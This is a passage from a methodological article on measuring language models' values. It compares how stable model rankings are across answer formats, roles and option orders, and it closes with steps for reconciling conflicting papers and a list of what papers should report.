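The correlations for role and topic could not have reached 1, because each role and topic had its own scenarios. By the study's estimate, perfectly stable models would have had correlations of 0.80 and 0.56 across roles. Even allowing for this limit, the order of models on the secular axis changed considerably with the role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role on both axes, but the small model T-lite moved from 19th to 4th on the emancipative axis. The evidence supports claims about which models are at the extremes, but not about the order of those in the middle.

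Every model chose between the same two options, and the prompt template never varied, so none of these changes altered the answer format. The results are good evidence that a ranking can stay the same when scores shift a lot, but they don't show that it would hold if models gave ratings or free text instead.

### A correlation near zero

*GYROval* justifies using a single format by citing a median correlation of about 0.04 between models' questionnaire answers and their free text. The figure comes from *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), which tested 35 configurations of open models, 20 of them chatbots and 15 base models. It measured how strongly each model expressed psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, power and benevolence.

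The 0.04 is a correlation between two orderings of values within a model, not between rankings of models. For each of 14 configurations, the researchers ordered the ten values by the model's questionnaire answers and by its free text, then correlated the two orders. These sources differed in their questions as well as their format. The questionnaire describes 40 imaginary people and asks how similar the respondent is to each. For the free text, the model was given 5,144 situations, such as moral dilemmas and everyday conflicts, and wrote what should be done and why.

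The same study also compared three formats on the same situations: models rated prepared responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them shown in both orders, and wrote their own. For the 17 configurations with complete data, the median correlations between the rankings of the ten values were much higher.

| Comparison | Same situations | Median correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire and free text | No | 0.04 |
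| Ratings and free text | Yes | 0.43 |
| Choices and free text | Yes | 0.50 |
| Ratings and choices | Yes | 0.73 |

Most of the apparent lack of agreement in the first row therefore disappears once the situations match. The figures for free text are still moderate, and scoring errors could lower them further below the true agreement. In general,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

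where a measure's reliability is the correlation between two independent attempts at the same measurement. If the reliabilities were 0.8 and 0.3 (made-up values), two formats in perfect agreement would show a correlation of only 0.49. Reading ten values out of a short text is hard. The main scoring software found no value at all in almost half of the free answers, and three people who labelled 200 of them agreed only moderately.

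An opposite error is also possible, because the same software scored the prepared responses and the free text. If it tends to score text as benevolent, both will look benevolent. The questionnaire has a fixed scoring key, so this bias doesn't affect it. The true agreement on matched situations could therefore be higher or lower than 0.43 to 0.50.

The agreement was weaker for individual situations. Chetvergov and colleagues compared the values in each free answer with those in the response the model had rated highly for the same situation, and with those from a random other situation. The free answers were closer to the same-situation responses by a median of 0.07, on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1. In one case, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to advice about personal growth and a support network, preferred a different response in every paired comparison, and wrote about consulting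 a divorce lawyer in its free answer. A model's overall order of values may carry over to free text even when its priorities in a particular situation do not.

Ratings predicted choices better. In the ten configurations that passed all the study's checks, the model typically chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. When models later had to choose between their own free answer and the prepared ones, all 17 configurations with enough data preferred their own, with a median score of 0.79 on a scale from −1 to +1. This links free text to choices without scoring software, but a model might prefer its own text for its style or detail rather than for the values it expresses.

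### What could reconcile these results

Part of the disagreement depends on whether both formats used the same items, and part on how hard it was to extract an answer from the free text. Huang's ratings and free-text answers agreed closely, but both concerned the same dilemmas, and a judge had to identify only one thing in each text.

The choice of models matters because a change of format can easily reorder models with similar scores. Suppose a new format changes the gap between any two models by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points. Two models that start 5 points apart will swap places 31% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for two that start 30 points apart. Merzlyakova's three models were within 6 points of each other in multiple choice, while the 20 models in *GYROval* spanned 29 points. The same format effect could reorder the first ranking and leave the second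 mostly unchanged.

Counterbalancing the order of answer options can make a ranking look more or less stable. Chetvergov and colleagues found a position preference in all 18 configurations they could test, with the first option chosen between 39% and 66% of the time. GYROval's main test never swapped the options. Of the 141 scenarios whose options could be classified automatically, 129 had the emancipative or secular option second. A model that tends to pick the second option would score high in every role, topic and language, and would keep its rank for a reason unrelated to values. The position preferences in Chetvergov's study spanned 27 points, almost as much as the whole range of GYROval scores. However, the two studies used different models and questions, and a pilot for GYROval found no substantial order effect, though its authors have no record of how large the pilot was or which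 models it covered.

Researchers also disagree about how much agreement is enough. *GYROval* describes a study by Trhlik and colleagues (2026) that ranked nine models on emotions and personality traits in five settings. The study's measure of agreement converts to an average rank correlation of about 0.58, and Trhlik and colleagues concluded that the rankings depended on the setting. *GYROval* found correlations of 0.65 and 0.35 across roles and concluded that the ranking held. The conclusions differ because the studies asked different questions, not because the data conflict. Trhlik and colleagues asked whether the rankings were the same, while *GYROval* asked whether they were more alike than chance would make them.

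### Two papers that disagree

A reader with two conflicting papers can often settle the matter, or at least narrow it down, in this order.

1. Write down each conclusion as a claim about a score, a sign, a ranking or an item pattern. If they are different kinds of claim, both may be true.
2. Keep only the items that both papers used, or failing that, the same topics, and recalculate both results.
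3. Apply one readout to both sets of replies. This is possible for published free text, but not for a record of option letters.
4. Treat non-answers the same way in both, and calculate the bounds if there are many.
5. Average over the option orders. If a paper used only one order, treat its result as uncertain by the size of the order effects found in similar models.
6. If the conflict remains, run one shared format on both papers' models.

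Reproducing one published number from each paper with its original prompt is a useful check before the last step. If that fails, the model or the software has probably changed, and a new comparison won't explain the old results. The shared format should suit the claim in dispute. Debevc and colleagues found that letting a model write before it chooses can change its scores, so the procedure has to match as well as the options.

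The explanation also depends on which shared format is used. In this made-up example, the two papers tested different models, and the first reported −0.50 from yes/no questions while the second reported −0.10 from free text.

| Format | First paper's models | Second paper's models |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | −0.50 (published) | −0.20 (rerun) |
| Free text | −0.15 (rerun) | −0.10 (published) |

A reader who reruns only the first paper's models, using free text, will find that they go from −0.50 to −0.15, and will attribute 0.35 of the 0.40 difference between the papers to the format and 0.05 to the models. A reader who reruns only the second paper's models, using the yes/no questions, will attribute 0.10 to the format and 0.30 to the models. Both calculations are correct, because the format has a larger effect on the first paper's models than on the second's. Showing this requires results for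 both sets of models in both formats.

A rerun does not need to cover every item. If the difference between the two formats has a standard deviation of 0.8 across items, 50 items give a margin of error of about 0.22, and 200 items give 0.11. Fifty items would be enough to detect the effect of 0.35, but not the effect of 0.10.

### What a paper has to report

Most of these steps need data that only the original researchers have. The requirements below would let a reader carry them out.

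| What to report | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Every item, with the result for each one | Comparing the same items, and checking the item pattern |
| The full prompts, including any system prompt | Rerunning the format |
| Exact model versions, temperature, reasoning setting and reasoning tokens used | Separating a change of model from a change of format |
| Results for each option order | Removing position effects |
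| Non-answers of each kind, for each model and item | Applying another treatment, or calculating bounds |
| The readout, with the judge's instructions and its error rates for each model | Correcting the scores |
| The replies themselves | Applying a different readout |
| The human data and the formula for distance, if the paper compares models with people | Checking whether two papers mean the same thing by "close" |

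Chetvergov and colleagues set a useful rule for missing data. They decided in advance that a claim needed at least 80% valid replies in each of their four sets of situations, and they reported anything below that as unmeasured, not as zero. Of the 35 configurations, 18, mostly base models, gave too little usable data to test whether ratings predict choices. Readers could have mistaken a ranking of the other 17 for a complete one if it hadn't mentioned these exclusions. When a model changed its choice after the options swapped places, the researchers counted the pair as a tie and kept it in the average, because dropping such pairs would have made the models look more decided than they were.

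Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers also register their experiments before running them. Otherwise, a team can try several formats and publish only the most striking result, and a reader comparing that paper with another would have no way to know.
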